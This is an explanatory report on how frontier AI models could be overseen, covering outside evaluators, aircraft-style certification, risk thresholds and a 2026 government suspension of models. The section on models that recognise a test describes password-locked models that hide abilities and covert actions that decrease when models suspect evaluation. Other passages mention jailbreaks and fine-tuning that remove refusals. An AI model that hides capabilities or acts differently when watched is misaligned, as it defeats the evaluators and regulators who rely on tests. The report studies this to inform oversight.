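In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other staff more cautious about talking to evaluators.

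### What each could stop, and who pays

| | Bank examiners | INPO reviewers | Embedded AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Banks, through compulsory fees | Plant operators, through dues | Varies: Anthropic pays Accenture, while non-profits may use their own funds |
| What they can stop | Their agencies can restrict a bank's business | Nothing directly, but the NRC can close a plant | Nothing directly |
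| Who sees the findings | Mostly the bank and its regulators | Mostly the industry | The public, in many cases after redactions |
| Who can end the arrangement | The government | The industry | The developer |

The evaluators' main advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are confidential, is that their reports are public. Their main weakness is that they need the developer's consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that some METR staff have close social ties to AI companies. Small staffs also limit the evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," a security executive told Global Security Mag, adding that large banks have whole teams of examiners.

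Money can also compromise independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. But it pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Donations avoid that conflict but may not last. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a non-profit but small compared with what the developers spend.

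For now, a court may be better able than an evaluator to force a developer to change. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit concerns how the whole company tests and monitors its models, but it came four months after the attack.

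Congress could connect evaluators to someone with the power to act. Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could then go to court. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke the licence of an auditor whose work proved unreliable. The federal examiners proposed in the November hazard-level framework would come closest to the banking model, but they would need legal authority to order changes. The government would also have to recruit people whose skills AI companies pay heavily for.

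## Can a frontier model be certified as an aircraft is?

A detailed 2024 proposal shows how a regulator could copy the steps of aircraft certification, but those steps would not yet give the same assurance for AI. Aircraft engineers know roughly how often parts fail and what conditions the aircraft will fly in. AI developers lack comparable knowledge, their tests can give misleading results, and a model may no longer be at the frontier by the time a thorough review ends. In June 2026 the US government held back models from two companies anyway, without publishing what the companies had to prove.

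### Five phases of approval

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes the most detailed scheme, which adapts the FAA's type certification to AI. It would cover any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would need approval from a new agency, perhaps inside the Energy Department, before moving from one phase to the next.

| Phase | What the developer does | What ends the phase |
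|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Plans the model and consults the agency informally | A report of the planned training compute |
| Before training | Describes the model, its expected abilities and its security | Permission to train |
| Training | Trains under monitoring and agrees requirements and tests | A list of requirements, a test plan and the final model |
| Compliance | Runs the tests and argues that the model meets each requirement | Permission to deploy, with conditions |
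| After deployment | Repeats tests, reports incidents and accepts inspections | Nothing, unless the agency withdraws approval |

The agency would control training as well as release because a thief could steal the finished weights before the developer sold anything.

The list of requirements, called the certification basis, is the core of the scheme. The FAA's lists are specific. After take-off, for instance, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet up. Emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380.

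### An imaginary model goes through certification

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It must forecast how well saved versions of the model will perform at several points during training. For example, it predicts that the model will solve 35% to 45% of a set of hacking exercises a third of the way through training. The agency uses these forecasts to decide how secure the data centre must be. If the forecasts are too high, the developer pays for security it does not need, and if they are too low, it risks a pause in training. A board of officials and independent experts checks the forecasts and grants permission to train.

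A third of the way through training, the model solves 60% of the exercises. The developer has to revise its forecasts, and the board demands stronger security before training continues. Meanwhile, the two sides write the certification basis. Because the model can browse the web on its own, they add a special condition requiring it to obey the files that list which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid.

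After training, the developer runs the agreed tests. The agency has full access to the model, repeats a secret sample of the tests and adds some of its own. The model fails one requirement because customers who train it further can remove its refusals to help with hacking. If the developer changed the model, it would have to repeat many of the tests. It instead decides not to let customers train the model further, and the agency approves release on that condition.

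Months later, someone finds a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards. The developer tells the agency that it will retrain the model to resist the prompt. The model stays on sale while the developer and the agency repeat some of the tests. If inspectors later found that the developer had switched off a required safeguard, they could fine it or withdraw its approval.

### What an aircraft certificate relies on

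| Basis of certification | Aircraft | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | Engineers know them for many parts, from tests and service | Developers cannot break a model into parts with known failure rates |
| Operating conditions | The flight manual limits speed, weight and altitude, and trained crews follow it | Anyone can type anything, and some users look for weaknesses |
| Design | Changes need approval | Developers often retrain models, and customers connect them to new tools |
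| Accident record | Many decades | A few years, with no catastrophe to learn from |

An aircraft designer can multiply the failure rates of two independent systems, as in the cockpit display example, but the same calculation is unsafe for AI. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and a separate filter also catches 99%. If their failures were independent, one request in 10,000 would succeed. But an attacker can try many wordings until one gets past both, then reuse and share it.

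Developers have one advantage over aircraft manufacturers because they can test a model millions of times at little cost. If a model passes all of *n* tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Passing three million tests would therefore support an upper limit of one failure in a million requests. This estimate is valid only if the test requests resemble what real users will ask, and nobody has a reliable sample of the requests that lead to catastrophe.

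A model's abilities can also grow after testing, even if nobody changes its weights. For example, existing models became more capable when researchers found that asking them to write out their reasoning improved their answers. *Certified Safe* proposes that the agency and the developer repeat tests after release with the latest techniques. Those tests could reveal a new danger, but only after customers had access to the model.

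The proposal cites American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths since 2010 as a reason to copy the FAA. This count leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes because both happened abroad. In January 2025, after the proposal appeared, a collision near Washington killed all 64 people on a regional jet. The MAX crashes are relevant to judging certification, but this collision has little bearing on it.

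*Certified Safe* grades 12 obstacles to its own scheme and rates five as "deep", meaning that the scheme cannot succeed without significant further work. Two of these are listing every requirement a safe model must meet and showing that a model meets each one. The other three are secret use of an unapproved model, a compute threshold that goes out of date, and delays that weaken the American lead in AI.

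### Models that recognise a test

Certification also depends on a product behaving the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen installed software in 11 million vehicles that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. An employee who defied supervisors revealed this to regulators in 2015, which is one reason the proposal recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. An AI developer could cheat in a similar way, because researchers have shown that a model can be made to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

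A model may also behave differently when tested without anyone intending it. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. The training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when they weakened it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

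This weakens the case for relying on millions of cheap tests. If a model can tell these tests from real use, running more of them gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested, but little information about how it behaves in real use.

Measuring what the newest models can do has also become harder. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need, but says its 2026 measurements of the newest models are not robust. To find a model's limit, evaluators need enough tasks that it fails, and these are slow and expensive to write when the model can already do work that takes a person many hours. A regulator that set a requirement based on task length might not be able to tell whether a new model had met it.

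### Years for an aircraft, weeks for a model

The FAA says that certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years. An airliner then stays in production for decades, so the manufacturer has time to recover the cost. *Certified Safe* assumed in 2024 that developers would release a new generation of models every one to two years. By 2026 a model could lead the field for only a few weeks, so even a three-month review would last longer than the model's lead.

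The scheme saves time because the requirements and tests are agreed during training, which usually takes several months. Reviews could also become faster with practice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cut its median review time for a new drug from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, although those figures exclude years of clinical trials.

A delay that applied equally to every American developer would not change their positions relative to one another, but it would help foreign developers and those who publish their weights. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so by the time a long review ended, people might already be able to download a model similar to the one under review.

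Staffing could cause further delay. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 people, while only about 5% of Americans with doctorates in AI work in government. The number of applicants could also grow. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that the cost of matching a model at its compute threshold would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If the agency raised the threshold to limit its workload, it would miss some dangerous models.

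### Should a numerical risk limit decide?

Regulators in other industries often state how much risk is too much. British nuclear regulators, for example, consider a plant's annual risk of killing any given member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

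In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examine whether AI could have similar limits. They define a risk threshold by the likelihood and severity of harm, not by ability alone. A model with a dangerous ability may pose little risk if few people have access to it or if society has good defences.

A risk threshold could help set a capability threshold, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most one successful biological attack per 1,000 years, and that ten groups attempt an attack each year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 10,000. Experts would work out which abilities could give that much help, and the developer would test for them.

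But if 100 groups try each year, the permitted increase falls to 1 in 100,000. Intelligence agencies may have only a rough idea of how many groups are trying, and no realistic trial with volunteers could detect such a small change. This is the main reason Koessler and colleagues advise against basing decisions on risk estimates alone. They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, which developers can test more reliably, and using risk thresholds to help set them. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way, to judge which general requirements to impose on plants.

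The Future of Life Institute's RT2 tier, by contrast, would make a numerical risk limit a condition of approval. That would be clearer in theory, but developers would have a strong incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each step of an attack, such as acquiring or releasing a pathogen, so that no one person can easily influence the overall estimate.

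The limits also depend on political choices. The acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years, depending on the country and industry. For AI, someone would have to decide what to compare a new model with. If each company measured only the risk its model added to the existing risk from competitors' models, they could all report small increases while the total risk kept growing.

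Even so, risk thresholds are useful before risk estimates become reliable. A company has to say in advance how much risk it would accept, which makes it harder to look at the results later and declare them acceptable. Koessler and colleagues propose that crossing a threshold could trigger a report to the regulator or extra tests by outsiders. They also argue that governments have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits.

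### Approval without published criteria

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to exclude only those users, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern".

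*Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after 19 days, with new safeguards and changes to who could use the models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a restricted rollout for two weeks.

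Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. The law firm advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. De Mooy goes further and objects to the lack of published criteria and deadlines.

The government based its order on national security, and there are reasonable arguments for some secrecy. If officials had learned of a way to misuse a model, describing it could have helped others misuse it too. Companies can also design products that barely meet a published limit, as they did under the chip export rules. But a government can hide the details of a threat and still publish the type of test a model must pass, who decides, and how long they have to decide.

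In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, and less than three weeks later it approved the inspections and repairs each had to undergo before flying again. *Certified Safe* cites the grounding as a reason to give an AI regulator the power to recall models. The Commerce Department showed in June that it could already force a recall, but neither the public nor other developers could tell what Anthropic had to fix.

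### For and against approval before release

In 2023 Sam Altman and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, both backed licensing in testimony to the Senate. The strongest argument for requiring approval before release is that some harms are too large to remedy afterwards. Courts can make a company pay for the damage it causes, but a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company, and victims could struggle to prove negligence when nobody fully understands how the model works. Requiring approval also lets the regulator see test results that a developer might otherwise keep private, and it gives the developer a reason not to cheat, because its next model will need approval too.

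Opponents point to delay and cost. *Certified Safe* accepts that approval rules slowed nuclear energy, and that small companies might need subsidies to get through the process. It also concedes that a developer could copy a newly trained model and use it inside the company without the agency knowing, which would be most tempting when the model was most valuable.

The details of a regulator's power to block a product matter as much as whether it has that power. Under the American drug law of 1938, regulators had only 60 days to block an unsafe drug before it could go on sale. In 1962, Congress gave them 180 days and required evidence that drugs worked. The American AI Security Act would start closer to the 1938 law, because a developer could release its model if the government missed its deadline.

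### Staggered release, private verifiers and safety cases

With a **staggered release**, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong, much like phased drug trials. This produces evidence from real use, which helps if the model behaves differently in tests. However, a small trial is unlikely to reveal rare misuse. If one user in a million would attempt an attack, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 1% chance of including such a person. Staggered release also does not work for published weights, because the developer cannot take them back.

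The FRONTIER Act proposes that **licensed private verifiers** do the checking under government supervision. They could pay staff more than the government does and hire faster. *Certified Safe* objects that a handful of developers cannot support a competitive market of verifiers, that competing verifiers would not share what they learned, and that developers could not safely trust small firms with their most valuable models. The last objection looks weaker now that Anthropic has given METR's staff access to its internal tools. The first is still serious, because a verifier with only a few possible clients has a financial reason not to fail any of them.

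A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Railways and submarine builders already use them. An AI developer might argue that its model cannot help an amateur make a weapon, and support that with separate claims about the model's knowledge, its safeguards and the difficulty of the laboratory work. Safety cases suit new kinds of model better than a fixed list of requirements does, and *Certified Safe* proposes them for requirements that no single test can settle. But the developer chooses the argument, so the reviewer has to notice what it leaves out.

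Some researchers have suggested giving each claim in a safety case a probability and combining them. If a case depends on 20 independent claims and the assessors are 99.7% sure of each, there is about a 6% chance that at least one is wrong. An aircraft manufacturer would have to redesign a system with that much doubt about a catastrophic failure, whereas an AI regulator would have to decide whether to accept it.
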